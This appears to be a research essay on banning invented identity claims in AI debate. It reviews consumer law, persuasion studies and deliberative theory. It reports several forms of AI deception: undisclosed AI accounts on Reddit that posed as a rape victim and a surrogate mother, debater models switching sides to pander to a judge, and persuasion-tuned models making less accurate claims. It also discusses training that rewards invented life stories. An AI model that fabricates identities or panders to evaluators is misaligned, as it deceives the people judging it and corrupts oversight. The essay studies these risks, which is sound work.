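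Anthropic's November 2025 test comes closer to an actual debate. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one to argue for a Democratic policy and one to argue for the Republican alternative, and a grader compares the two answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness. A model that wrote a full essay for one party and a grudging paragraph for the other would score badly. That is the right result for a debater too, because arguing one side half-heartedly gives the other an unearned win. But the score doesn't count identity claims, so two equally good essays could open with "as a lifelong Democrat" and "as a lifelong Republican" and still look balanced.

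Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target, not a claim that its models already behave that way. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own written rules. In the main comparison, each company's model answered test questions, and a model from the same company judged whether the answers complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% against an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% against OpenAI's rules. GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did better on presenting varied political opinions.

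Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to current compliance. A more useful finding is that OpenAI's models scored better on rules that required something visible in the answer, such as a range of opinions, than on rules that depended on how the answer might affect a reader. The grading method also has a weakness for debate, because a debater and a grader trained by the same company could misread a rule in the same way, and the grader would then count the shared error as compliance. An identity check would be safer using another developer's model.

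### Fake reviewers and chatbots with licences

Consumer law contains the closest match to a ban on invented experience. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, which forbids businesses to create or sell reviews that materially misrepresent, expressly or by implication, whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was like. A business would break this rule if it created a stairgate review by the single mother who waited nine months, because she does not exist.

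The FTC's rule covers only false claims, so it resembles the narrow version of an identity-neutral rule, and an enforcer has to establish whether a claim is false. That can mean tracing accounts and purchase records when the reviewers are human, but the answer would nearly always be obvious for an AI debater. The rule covers commerce, so it would not help a debate judge, and it would not have applied to the AI accounts in the Reddit experiment, which had nothing to sell.

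The FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation, and in December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies. In 2024 it used its older, general powers to take action against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could turn a few words from a user into a detailed review, including details the user had never supplied. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the service. The FTC cancelled the order in December 2025, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal standard and that the order burdened AI innovation. Part of the dispute was whether a company is responsible for a tool that makes false reviews easy to write when nobody has shown that a particular customer posted one.

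California has gone further on professional identity. AB 489, a state law in force since January 2026, bars developers and deployers of AI systems from using terms, letters or phrases that imply a healthcare licence, and from suggesting that a licensed human is giving the advice. A chatbot that signs itself "M.D." breaks the law even if its medical advice is good. The boards that license doctors, nurses and other health workers can enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation.

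An older California law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Clearly disclosing that it is a bot is a complete defence. An organiser who announces at the start that both debaters are AI systems would meet that standard, but the judge could still sympathise with a debater that presents itself as a single mother.

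### Words, facts and inferences

These rules differ most in what someone has to establish before calling a speech a breach.

| Setting | What the rule forbids | What an enforcer must establish | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trials | Advocates' personal knowledge and opinions | What the lawyer said, and sometimes what it meant in context | Opponent objects; trial judge may tell jurors to disregard it |
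| World championship debating | No direct ban; bare appeals to authority earn little credit | Whether the appeal adds a reason | Judges discount it |
| Debates with a fixed library | Outside evidence | Whether the source is in the library | Judges assess the evidence |
| US product reviews | False claims about a reviewer or an experience | Whether the reviewer exists and used the product | FTC warns or seeks penalties |
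| California health chatbots | Terms implying a health licence | Which terms appeared, and what they implied | Licensing boards pursue the company |

Drafters can write the most precise rules when a breach consists of particular words, such as "M.D." after a chatbot's name or "as a single mother" in a debater's speech. A designer could add the lawyers' ban on personal opinion to the middle version of an identity-neutral rule without making it much vaguer, though some phrases would still need interpretation. For example, "I think she is honest" is vouching, but "I think the figures are wrong" usually just introduces an argument.

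A referee has to read a remark in context to decide what it implies. The FTC's and California's rules both cover implied claims, but their officials can investigate at length and bring only the cases they consider strong. Debate training may produce thousands of speeches a day, and an enforcer would have to rule on all of them, including the doubtful ones. The broad version of an identity-neutral rule would therefore require much more judgement than these agencies ordinarily exercise, and much faster decisions.

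## How far do identity claims sway judges?

An identity-neutral rule is worth having only if identity claims change verdicts. Nobody has measured how often they do so in AI debates. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which an AI system tries to persuade people with no opposing debater present, so the effects are probably larger than they would be in a debate. Sounding like a member of the reader's party seems to make an AI system little or no more persuasive. Researchers know much less about the effect of explicitly claiming an identity.

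### Sounding like the reader's own party

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested what they call partisan role-play on 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote messages of roughly 187 words for or against three propositions: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The researchers told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican for some messages and gave it no role for others. Each participant read one message on each issue and rated their support for the proposition on a 100-point scale.

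The most useful comparison is between role-play that matched the reader's party and no role-play. When the messages argued for a proposition, matched role-play raised support by a further 1.23 points (p = 0.258). When they argued against one, support was 1.28 points higher with matched role-play (p = 0.244), so the role-play made those messages slightly less persuasive. Neither difference is statistically significant. The average effect on persuasion is about zero, and the p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 points in either direction.

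Matched role-play did a little better against role-play as a member of the other party, by 1.71 points for messages in favour and 0.58 points for messages against, but again neither difference was significant. The experiment could detect somewhat larger effects, since GPT-4 with no role beat messages by professional political consultants by 3.01 and 2.35 points, and both differences were significant.

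Some issues were exceptions. Matched role-play beat mismatched role-play by 4.26 points when the message claimed that elections are rigged, and by 3.69 points when it opposed vaccine mandates. Both results remained significant after a correction for testing several issues. Compared with no role-play, matched role-play's only advantage was 2.55 points on rigged elections, which was not significant after the correction. The study's *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models* report a firmer result for Democrats alone. A Democratic-sounding GPT-4 moved them 3.71 points further toward believing that elections are rigged.

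These exceptions may have more to do with argument than with identity. Hackenburg and colleagues expected role-play to work partly through similarity between author and reader, and partly through moral reframing, or defending a policy with values that the listener's party already holds. For example, a debater who wants a conservative judge to support faster housing benefit might stress that the state should pay its debts on time. No version of an identity-neutral rule should forbid that argument. The study also used only three messages for each combination of role, issue and side, so one unusually good message could have produced much of the difference seen on an issue.

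A more serious limitation is that the role-play was hard to recognise. Readers named the intended party only 46% of the time. Two of their six possible answers were for each party (strong or moderate), so blind guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. Even that baseline is too low, because readers tended to attribute messages to partisans even when no role had been assigned. According to the supplementary materials, they attributed messages written with no role to a Democrat 44.8% of the time and to a Republican 35.4%. Role-play raised these figures by only about 6 points each, to 51.1% for the Democratic role and 41.6% for the Republican one.

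Role-play led only about six more readers in every 100 to think that the author belonged to the intended party. If believing this had moved each of them by 10 points, a large effect, the average across all 100 would have risen by 0.6 points, which the experiment could not have distinguished from zero. The experiment shows that telling GPT-4 to write like a partisan gained little, but it doesn't show that readers are indifferent to an author's party.

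The experiment also did not test explicit claims of membership. The researchers told GPT-4 not to use party cues that would reveal its role, so no message should have opened with "as a lifelong Democrat". They expected overt cues to have a larger effect, since earlier research had found them persuasive. The narrow and middle versions of an identity-neutral rule would permit nearly everything in these messages, and only the broad version might forbid it. The study is therefore mostly evidence about how much a designer would gain by moving from the middle version to the broad one. For party identity, the gain seems to be very small, at least with a model of GPT-4's generation.

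### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich let AI systems make explicit identity claims. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum whose released comments Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed. Users there post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. Besides the rape victim and the black opponent of Black Lives Matter, the invented speakers included a former surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy.

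The team's own extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three conditions, to which the researchers assigned posts at random.

| Condition | What the AI system had to work with | Share of comments earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalisation | The post, plus guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13% to 25% |
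| Community aligned | Training on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | Not applicable | 3% | 2% to 3% |

These rates come from the 478 posts left after the team discarded deleted ones, which may be why they are much higher than 7.7% (137 deltas in 1,783 comments).

The experiment can't show that the invented identities contributed to this success, because none of its conditions assigned an identity claim. The personalisation condition gave the AI system information about the reader, rather than telling it what to say about itself, and raised the success rate by only about one point. A suitable experiment would have posted the same comment sometimes with the life story and sometimes without it.

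Comparing the released comments wouldn't solve the problem. Jaidka and Ahmed explain that the release doesn't show which condition or model produced each comment. Even if it did, the comments that claim an identity would differ from the rest in other ways. An AI system is more likely to pose as a surrogate mother in a thread about surrogacy, and people may be easier or harder to persuade on that topic for unrelated reasons. The comments also combined tactics. About three quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, so a poster who awarded a delta to a comment with a life story and a statistic might have been responding to the statistic.

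The comparison with human users has a similar weakness. Each AI comment had won a knockout contest between 16 drafts, judged by another AI model, whereas the human baseline covers ordinary first replies. Some of the human commenters presumably mentioned their own lives too, though Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier work on the forum in which most human counter-arguments contained no claim to authority of any kind.

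The knockout contest resembles a single step of debate training, because the system produced many candidates and kept the one that a judge found most persuasive. Appeals to personal experience were very common in the released comments, whereas only 3.9% appealed to formal credentials. If the AI judge favoured personal stories, the contest would have selected for them, which could help explain why they were so common. But the drafting models may have tended to write personal stories anyway, and the rejected drafts would be needed to check this.

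The full results will probably never be published. Forum users had not consented to the experiment, and the moderators complained to the university, which issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. A university spokesperson told the news site 404 Media that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The same article reproduces the prompt the researchers used to have an AI model profile posters, which included the false claim that the posters had given informed consent.

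### Do debaters adapt to the judge without being told to?

A rule against identity claims is useful only if debaters would otherwise make them. The Reddit accounts made them constantly, but those accounts were posing as people on a forum where people talk about their lives. An AI debater in front of a judge is in a different position and may make fewer of them.

Carro and colleagues provide the best evidence that debaters adapt to a judge. In their 2025 experiment on questions without right answers, they first asked four models for their own views on 300 dilemmas and matters of opinion, asking each question five times. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same. When models later changed sides, it was therefore unlikely to be because they had no settled preference.

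All four models then often switched to the side that a described judge would prefer, in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001 compared with choices made without a description). In one case, the model had put duty above retribution, so the researchers described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more in debate, so having an opponent did not consistently discourage pandering.

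This was partly prompted, since the models were given the goal of convincing the judge and the question described the judge's character. But nobody told them to side with the judge; they inferred that doing so might help.

Switching may not have been a good strategy. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective rather than play the part, and models won more often when they defended the side they had originally favoured. The judge's decisions depended mostly on the question. When both sides wrote their speeches at the same time, it chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, across 24 decisions that varied the debaters and the order of their speeches. This limits how often a debater's manner could change the verdict, although human judges might be less consistent.

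Most debate experiments assign the sides, so a debater can't please the judge by switching sides. It would have to change how it argues, for example by inventing an identity. Debaters in Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* could have done this but seldom seem to have tried. Two AI models searched their speeches on COVID-19 claims for a list of persuasion strategies. Both found debaters using conflicting evidence (facts that contradict the other side) in about 67% of debates, but rarely found them trying to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories.

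These debaters stuck to evidence because the claims were factual, the researchers supplied sources to cite, and the debaters were GPT-4o models not trained to win debates. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts might behave differently, especially on a question that no source can settle, such as road pricing.

The same researchers also tested whether AI judges' accuracy changes when debaters know who is judging. They gave the judges the age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants, and showed these profiles to the debaters in one condition but not in another. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they did not, so revealing it did no visible harm to accuracy. However, both debaters received the profile, so any advantage from tailoring arguments to the judge could have cancelled out.

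### Experiments that give an AI system an identity

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to testing explicit claims, though they mostly measure something other than a verdict. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans talked for ten minutes about environmental policy with a chatbot that answered as a typical member of the opposing party. Their feelings toward that party warmed by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. They knew they were talking to a chatbot and were there to learn what the other side thinks, so an assigned identity can evidently have an effect without deceiving anyone. But people can feel warmer toward Republicans without agreeing with a Republican proposal. The figure also compares feelings before and after the conversation, so it includes the effect of everything the chatbot said as well as the party it represented.

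*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) has a more suitable design. The researchers assigned a GPT-4.1 chatbot both a party and a position on an issue, so that a Democrat might talk to a "Republican" chatbot that agreed with them. They also measured whether participants' own positions moved. A test of identity claims has to separate the speaker's party from the speaker's position, because a judge who favours a debater may simply like its conclusion. However, the paper's main result concerns polarisation, whereas a debate judge decides who argued better.

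Announcing a loyalty can also backfire. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 participants, found that a chatbot became less persuasive about common misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), AI-written charity appeals aimed at the wrong demographic group did worse than appeals aimed at no specific group. Argyle et al. (2025) found that even messages customised to a reader's traits and beliefs were not much more persuasive than a single generic message.

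Claiming an identity probably carries similar risks to customising a message. A debater that calls itself a lifelong Democrat may gain with a Democratic judge and lose with a Republican one. If it doesn't know which it faces, it can't tell whether the claim will help or hurt. An organiser could therefore remove much of the incentive for partisan claims by telling debaters nothing about the judge. This would do less to discourage a debater from claiming to be a single mother who waited nine months for housing benefit, since judges of either party may sympathise with her.

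Claims of personal experience may also be more persuasive than party labels. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed contested motions with an AI model, and those who changed their minds rated how persuasive its statements had been. Personal stories were rated highest, at 50%, compared with 34% for logical appeals. These figures are suggestive at best, because the stories were not assigned at random and people can be wrong about what changed their minds. When participants told their own personal stories, the model changed its position 40% of the time, so replacing human judges with AI models may not solve the problem.

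AI judges seem less sensitive than people to a plain label. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) showed people and three AI models identical arguments under different labels, such as "human" or "AI", and asked them to assess logical fallacies. The labels biased the people more than the models. But an AI judge that ignores a label may still be swayed by an anecdote, because an anecdote adds content that looks like evidence.

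Telling judges that both debaters are AI systems may not make the debaters much less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no difference in persuasiveness between messages with and without an AI label. But those messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which are just as sound when an AI presents them. A label could matter more for a debater's claim to have waited nine months for housing benefit, which has no factual basis if the debater is an AI.

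### How large is the plausible gain?

The experiments mostly report movement on an opinion scale, but a debate judge has to choose a side. The effect on verdicts depends on how many judges are close to undecided. Suppose judges' final leanings are spread evenly over a 100-point scale, and judges vote for one side above 50 and the other below it. A one-point push then changes about 1 verdict in 100. If the leanings cluster around 50 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the same push changes nearly 3. A push of 1.5 points, the upper end of the interval for partisan role-play, would change between 1.5 and 4 verdicts in 100.

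That is a reasonable upper estimate for implied party identity, at least where the role-play is as hard to recognise as GPT-4's was. Explicit claims could do more, especially claims of personal experience. The closest figure for a debate is the 8.6-point shift that rhetorical devices produced in the detective-story experiment, but that figure was probably somewhat inflated and the devices did not include identity claims. An explicit claim by one debater could therefore plausibly sway between zero and about 8 verdicts in 100, most likely in the lower half of that range. A badly chosen claim would lose the debater verdicts. This range is a judgement based on indirect evidence, and a single good experiment could overturn it.

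Such an experiment would not be hard to run. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) randomised whether a chatbot arguing for immigration introduced itself as a human participant or as an AI system. A debate researcher could similarly randomise whether a debater says "as a single mother".

An identity claim can sway judges without making them less accurate. Suppose judges are right in 70% of factual debates, and an identity claim moves 4 verdicts in 100 toward the debater who makes it. If the wrong debater makes the claim in every debate, accuracy falls to 66%, and a perfectly enforced rule would restore the lost 4 points. If the right debater makes it in half of the debates and the wrong debater makes it in the other half, accuracy is 74% in the first half and 66% in the second, which still averages 70%. A rule would then make verdicts depend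 more on the arguments without making them right more often. Debaters who are wrong do have more reason to make identity claims, because they have weaker evidence, but nobody has shown that they do so more often.

The gain from an identity claim should be largest where human judges decide questions of value, the debaters know something about those judges, and only one side makes an effective claim. It should be close to zero for factual questions with good sources and debaters that haven't been trained to win. Even a small effect on each verdict could matter in training, because a habit that wins 52 debates in 100 earns more reward than one that wins 50. Training may reinforce the habit until both debaters tell a life story in every speech. The stories would then largely cancel out, and the judge would be reading two invented life stories in place of some of the argument.

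## What do the rules cost in argument quality?

Banning invented life stories would leave more room for argument, but personal stories also have legitimate uses. A true story can be evidence, win a hearing for a sound argument that a judge would otherwise dismiss, and help the judge understand how a decision would affect the people who have to live with it. Debates under an identity-neutral rule might therefore lose some evidence, persuasive force or understanding, even if nobody misapplied the rule. Without direct tests in AI debate, the best guides are the logic of testimony, experiments on how people respond to stories and facts, and a long dispute among political theorists about whom impersonal argument excludes.

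### When testimony supports a conclusion

Testimony is a person's report of what they have seen or lived through, offered as evidence. It supports a conclusion if the judge would be more likely to hear it when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 indicates strong support, and a ratio of 1 indicates none.

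Suppose the judge in the housing-benefit debate wants to know how often a long wait makes a claimant lose their home, and thinks that 20% and 2% are equally likely answers. The organiser picks a long-waiting claimant at random, and the claimant truthfully reports losing a flat this way. That report is ten times as likely if the rate is 20%, so the judge should be about 91% confident in the higher figure.

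Now suppose an AI debater says, "I waited nine months and lost my flat." A debater that invents experiences to win would say this whether the true rate was 20% or 2%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge should be exactly as uncertain as before. Banning the sentence therefore loses no evidence. Walton's scheme gave the same result because the debater was never in a position to know.

A quotation from a real claimant falls between these cases, because the debater chose it. If the city has 5,000 long waits on file, about 100 claimants lost their homes even at the 2% rate, and a debater who searches the files will find one. A debater who quotes that person to suggest that such losses are common therefore gives the judge almost no evidence of how common they are.

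The same quotation can refute a different claim. Suppose the opponent says that nobody loses a home over a late payment because the city always covers the rent. One verified case disproves this, however the debater found it. Testimony can also explain how something happens. A claimant might describe how the housing office twice lost her documents and restarted her claim each time. The average waiting time wouldn't reveal this. Her account might also help the opponent, since deciding claims faster doesn't stop an office from losing documents.

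People are also the best source on how bad an experience was for them. The city's records may show that a family fell two months behind on rent, but not that the parents stopped answering the door. On a question of value, the judge has to weigh one harm against another, and a person's own account is evidence of how large a harm was.

All three versions of the identity-neutral rule allow quoted testimony, but a designer could easily write a stricter rule that bans all first-person accounts of experience, whoever gives them. Someone enforcing the broad version might also want to remove quotations, because a judge may come to associate a debater with the people it quotes. Without the quoted claimant, the debater could only assert that some people lose their homes, and the opponent could only deny it. Losing that evidence would hurt the side that had found a true counterexample.

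### Stories, facts and respect

The best-known evidence that personal experience has an advantage over facts is *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021), which reports 15 studies of Americans. Yet people expected facts to earn more respect. When asked what would make them respect an opposing moral opinion, about 56% of 251 participants mentioned facts and statistics, and 21% mentioned personal experience.

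Their reactions to particular opponents showed the opposite. In one experiment, 177 participants read about people who disagreed with them on taxes, coal or guns. Some of these opponents based their opinion on an experience, such as losing a job because of new coal regulations, and others on facts they had read. Participants had more respect for the opponents who relied on experience, by 0.38 standard deviations, and rated them as more rational. The gap was about 0.3 standard deviations in a representative sample of 1,565 people who read real statistics or real experiences about guns, and 0.54 for readers of *New York Times* opinion articles. The paper also pools its studies into a single effect of 1.86, more than three times as large as any of these results, so the individual results look like a safer guide.

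The most effective experiences were relevant to the issue and involved harm. Whose experience it was also mattered. Average respect was 5.08 for opponents who had suffered themselves, 4.66 for those whose friend or relative had suffered, and 4.21 for those who had only read about someone who suffered. "I waited nine months and lost my flat" should be among the most effective stories, because it is relevant, involves harm and is first-hand. A debater who replaces it with "one claimant told the city's inquiry" is closer to the opponent who had only read about someone's suffering. The fall from 5.08 to 4.21 is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which suggests that switching to quoted testimony noticeably reduces respect.

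However, this research does not show that a debater would lose votes. Kubin and colleagues deliberately measured respect, not persuasion, and a judge can respect a debater and still vote for the other side. Personal experience had an advantage only in moral disagreements. When people agreed with the speaker, or disagreed about something like which blender to buy, facts earned as much respect. The speakers were also human. The researchers think personal experiences earn respect because they are hard to doubt, but a judge who knows that the speaker is an AI system has a strong reason to doubt any personal experience it claims, such as renting a flat.

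Losing some of that respect may also be a good thing. In a study of immigration policy with 1,412 participants, people rated a layperson's personal experience as truer (4.77) than a scientist's own research (4.47) or a layperson's facts (3.75). Though an honest account of one person's life may well be true, a judge who trusts it more than research on a question about thousands of people is making a mistake, which a debater with a good story can exploit.

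### Why persuasive force is a poor measure

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), a much larger study, directly measured how well AI systems persuade people. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of up to ten turns. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts. One was simply an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and others specified a strategy, such as storytelling, presenting information, or appealing to the listener's moral values.

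Presenting information worked best, moving opinion 2.29 points further than the basic prompt (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best strategy gained 1.37 points, so storytelling gained no more than that. Appealing to the listener's values did worse than the basic prompt, and so did deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning technique that combines personal stories with non-judgemental listening. On these figures, a debater that gave up stories and concentrated on evidence would probably become more persuasive.

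This doesn't necessarily contradict Kubin and colleagues, because respecting a person is different from agreeing with their position. The studies also differed greatly in how much information they presented. A typical speaker in the earlier experiments supported an opinion with a fact or two, which an opponent can easily doubt. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to present information, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

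But the claims also became less accurate. When told to present information, that version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell in two of the three experiments, from 70% to 56% and from 82% to 72%. A good argument needs true premises, and in these conversations the instruction that made the models most persuasive also made their premises less reliable.

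The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models that have to produce many facts may run out of true ones. Listeners apparently responded to how much information they heard and could not reliably tell which parts were wrong.

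This suggests that an identity-neutral rule could indirectly make arguments worse. If debaters can no longer win with stories, training may teach them to win with long lists of facts, some of them false. That would still be better in one way, because an opponent can check a false statistic about housing benefit but not an invented childhood. However, an opponent with three short turns can't check 25 claims. A word limit would help, though word limits have their own drawbacks.

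Losing persuasive force matters most when it makes the correct side less likely to win. Suppose the evidence favours letting AI systems decide benefit claims, but the judge strongly opposes it. The judge may dismiss the statistics as propaganda but listen to a claimant's story. But a debater on the wrong side can invent an equally moving story about an AI system that wrongly refused a claim, so allowing invented stories gives the correct side no systematic advantage. A rule that allows only stories the judge can verify may give it one, at least on factual questions, because true testimony should be easier to find for true claims.

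### Does impersonal argument silence people?

Some political theorists object to impersonal argument as unfair. They criticize deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should make political decisions by exchanging reasons and not just by voting. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that supporters of this view can't guarantee everyone an equal opportunity to take part. People who already have little power tend to speak less, and others take them less seriously when they do speak, however good their reasons are. Sanders wanted to make room for testimony, so that people could tell others what their lives were like without first turning it into a case for a policy.

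Juries were a natural test because they require people of different backgrounds to reach a decision together. In a 1957 study of mock juries, men of high status were more likely to talk. Many other studies found that the foreperson was usually a man. In a 2006 study of real juries, jurors named women and men as influential equally often, but they were more likely to name people who seemed upper-class.

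The philosopher Iris Marion Young states the objection most fully in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*. She argues that people in different social positions know different things about how society works. For example, a housing official may know the average wait for a decision, while a claimant may know that the letters arrive after the deadlines printed on them. On this view, people who set aside their social positions before discussing housing benefit also set aside some of what they know.

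Young doubted that people could set aside their own standpoint. Someone who tries to reason from no particular standpoint may carry over their own assumptions without noticing, and people in other positions are best placed to point this out. Young therefore saw objectivity as something a group achieves by comparing and criticising partial views.

Young's argument was partly a response to Jean Elshtain, who feared that appeals to group identity would make discussion impossible. If one person claims that another can never understand because of their race, neither has anything left to say. Young agreed that some identity politics works this way, but thought that most claims made from a social position are appeals to justice, which the speaker must be ready to defend. The distinction matters for an identity-neutral rule because a claimant who describes the late letters invites questions about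 them, while one who says "As a single mother, I know what delay does" is trying to settle the matter.

Young also objected to the preference for calm, detached speech. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, describes the problem as people being in the room but not really being heard, because they don't speak in the expected way. Young's remedy included storytelling, figurative language and greetings, which speakers use to acknowledge the people they hope to persuade.

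### The reply from public reason

One answer from defenders of deliberative democracy is that their standards apply to fewer people than critics suppose. Public reason is the idea that those who exercise political power should justify it with reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept. The philosopher John Rawls, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, applies it to judges, government officials and candidates for office, not to every political discussion. A claimant can speak as personally as she likes at a public meeting, but the official who then changes the rules has to give reasons that people can accept without sharing her experience.

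Others reply that the ideal already condemns the exclusion that Sanders described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that people can establish valid political norms only through inclusive, uncoerced argument among participants in equal positions. A discussion in which poorer people can't get a hearing fails this test. The obvious response is that restating the ideal isn't enough if real discussions keep failing in the same way.

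Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson write in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that a primary aim of deliberation is to justify the decisions and laws that people impose on one another. Testimony alone rarely does this. If a city lets an AI system decide benefit claims because one claimant waited nine months, and the system wrongly refuses a second claimant, the second is entitled to ask why the first claimant's wait should determine the policy. Answering that question requires an explanation of how the two harms compare.

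Chambers, who is also a deliberative theorist, accepts most of Young's criticism but thinks it is a mistake to assume that having good reasons means speaking in a particular style. Excellent reasons can appear in an angry speech full of metaphors and be missing from a calm one. A designer should therefore not turn an identity-neutral rule into a rule against emotion. "Families are losing their homes while their files sit in a drawer" makes no claim about the speaker, so a debater should be free to say it.

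Hickerson and Gastil (2008), in *Assessing the Difference Critique of Deliberation*, tested part of the objection on 3,312 people who served as jurors in and around Seattle in 2004. They reasoned that if jury discussion silences people of lower status, those people should be less satisfied with it. Neither sex nor any other demographic factor had a significant direct effect on jurors' satisfaction with jury service as a whole, the quality of deliberation, the verdict or their treatment by other jurors. Deliberation didn't seem to require people to suppress their feelings either, since 83% of women and 74% of men reported feeling emotion during the trial.

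This is weak evidence that everyone received an equal hearing. Satisfaction is a poor measure of influence, because someone can be satisfied with a discussion in which nobody took up their point. About 87% of the jurors were white, so the study couldn't examine minority groups separately. The county's judges also limited what Hickerson and Gastil could ask about the jury room. Still, the results count against the strongest version of the objection, which predicts that women will leave such discussions feeling excluded.

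### When the speaker is a machine

Most of the fairness objection disappears when the rule applies only to AI debaters. A language model writes impersonal prose as easily as any other kind. It has no social position that gives it special knowledge of housing benefit, and it doesn't lose a say in how it is governed when an organiser tells it not to pose as a claimant. The ban may even help real claimants, because a judge who has read many invented accounts of being a single mother may start to doubt real ones.

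The rule would be unfair if it also applied to human speakers. If a claimant and an AI system argued in the same debate, the organiser should let the claimant speak from experience because she has relevant experience. That would give her a legitimate advantage over the AI system.

Young's worry about false neutrality still applies to AI debaters. Chambers reports her argument that people often use a dispassionate tone to make self-interested claims look neutral. Something similar can happen even when a debater has no interests. Officials write many of the published reports on housing benefit, so a debater that relies on them may describe a delay as a "backlog" to be managed and hardly mention what claimants do while they wait. The speech would contain no identity claims, and the judge could easily mistake the housing office's view for a neutral one.

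This omission affects how well the judge understands the stakes. A debater might correctly say that one claim in seven takes more than six months, and that an AI system would wrongly refuse 2% of claims. To decide whether the trade is worthwhile, the judge also needs to know how bad a six-month wait or a mistaken refusal is. People who have never claimed benefits may badly underestimate both.

However, the judge can learn this without believing that the debater has lived through it, just as readers learn a good deal about poverty from novels. Every version of the rule lets a debater describe an imagined claimant in the third person, so the rule itself does little to limit the judge's understanding, provided that debaters describe people's lives and not just their claim numbers. The greater danger is a one-sided description. If the judge reads a vivid account of waiting and only a percentage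 for wrongful refusals, the wait will probably seem worse than it should.

### Three ways to restore testimony

The simplest remedy is to let debaters quote real people from sources the judge can check. Debaters could then use testimony again to refute sweeping claims and explain how things go wrong, and the change requires very little from the organiser. Selection remains a problem, because each debater will look for the most striking case in the record. The remedy also favours people who already appear in records. Claimants who gave evidence to the city's inquiry had heard about it, had time to attend and felt able to address officials, so the fairness objection partly returns.

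A better but more expensive method is for the organiser to collect witness statements before the debate and give the same set to both debaters and the judge. Neither side can invent a witness or hide an inconvenient one. If the organiser picks the witnesses at random, their statements are also evidence of how common an outcome is. Suppose 3 of 12 randomly chosen claimants with long waits lost their homes. That result is about 160 times as likely if the true rate is 20% as if it is 2%. But 12 statements could hardly distinguish 20% from 30%, so the debaters would still need proper statistics for finer distinctions.

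The organiser would also have to judge whom to ask. This motion would need statements from people whom an automated system had wrongly refused as well as from people who had waited, because leaving out either group would favour one side. The organiser would then have to obtain the witnesses' consent and protect their privacy. This effort is reasonable for a debate that will inform a real decision about housing benefit, but not for thousands of training debates a day on different questions.

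For training, the most practical option is to pair a statistic with a described case. A debater might say:

"One claim in seven took more than six months last year. In a typical case, a father of two borrowed from his sister to pay the rent and still owed two months of it when the decision came."

Together, the statistic and the case show how common the problem is and what it is like. Kubin and colleagues suggest a similar combination for conversations between political opponents, starting with personal experience to build respect and then giving facts. In a debate, putting the statistic first is probably safer, because the judge then knows how much weight the case deserves before reading it.

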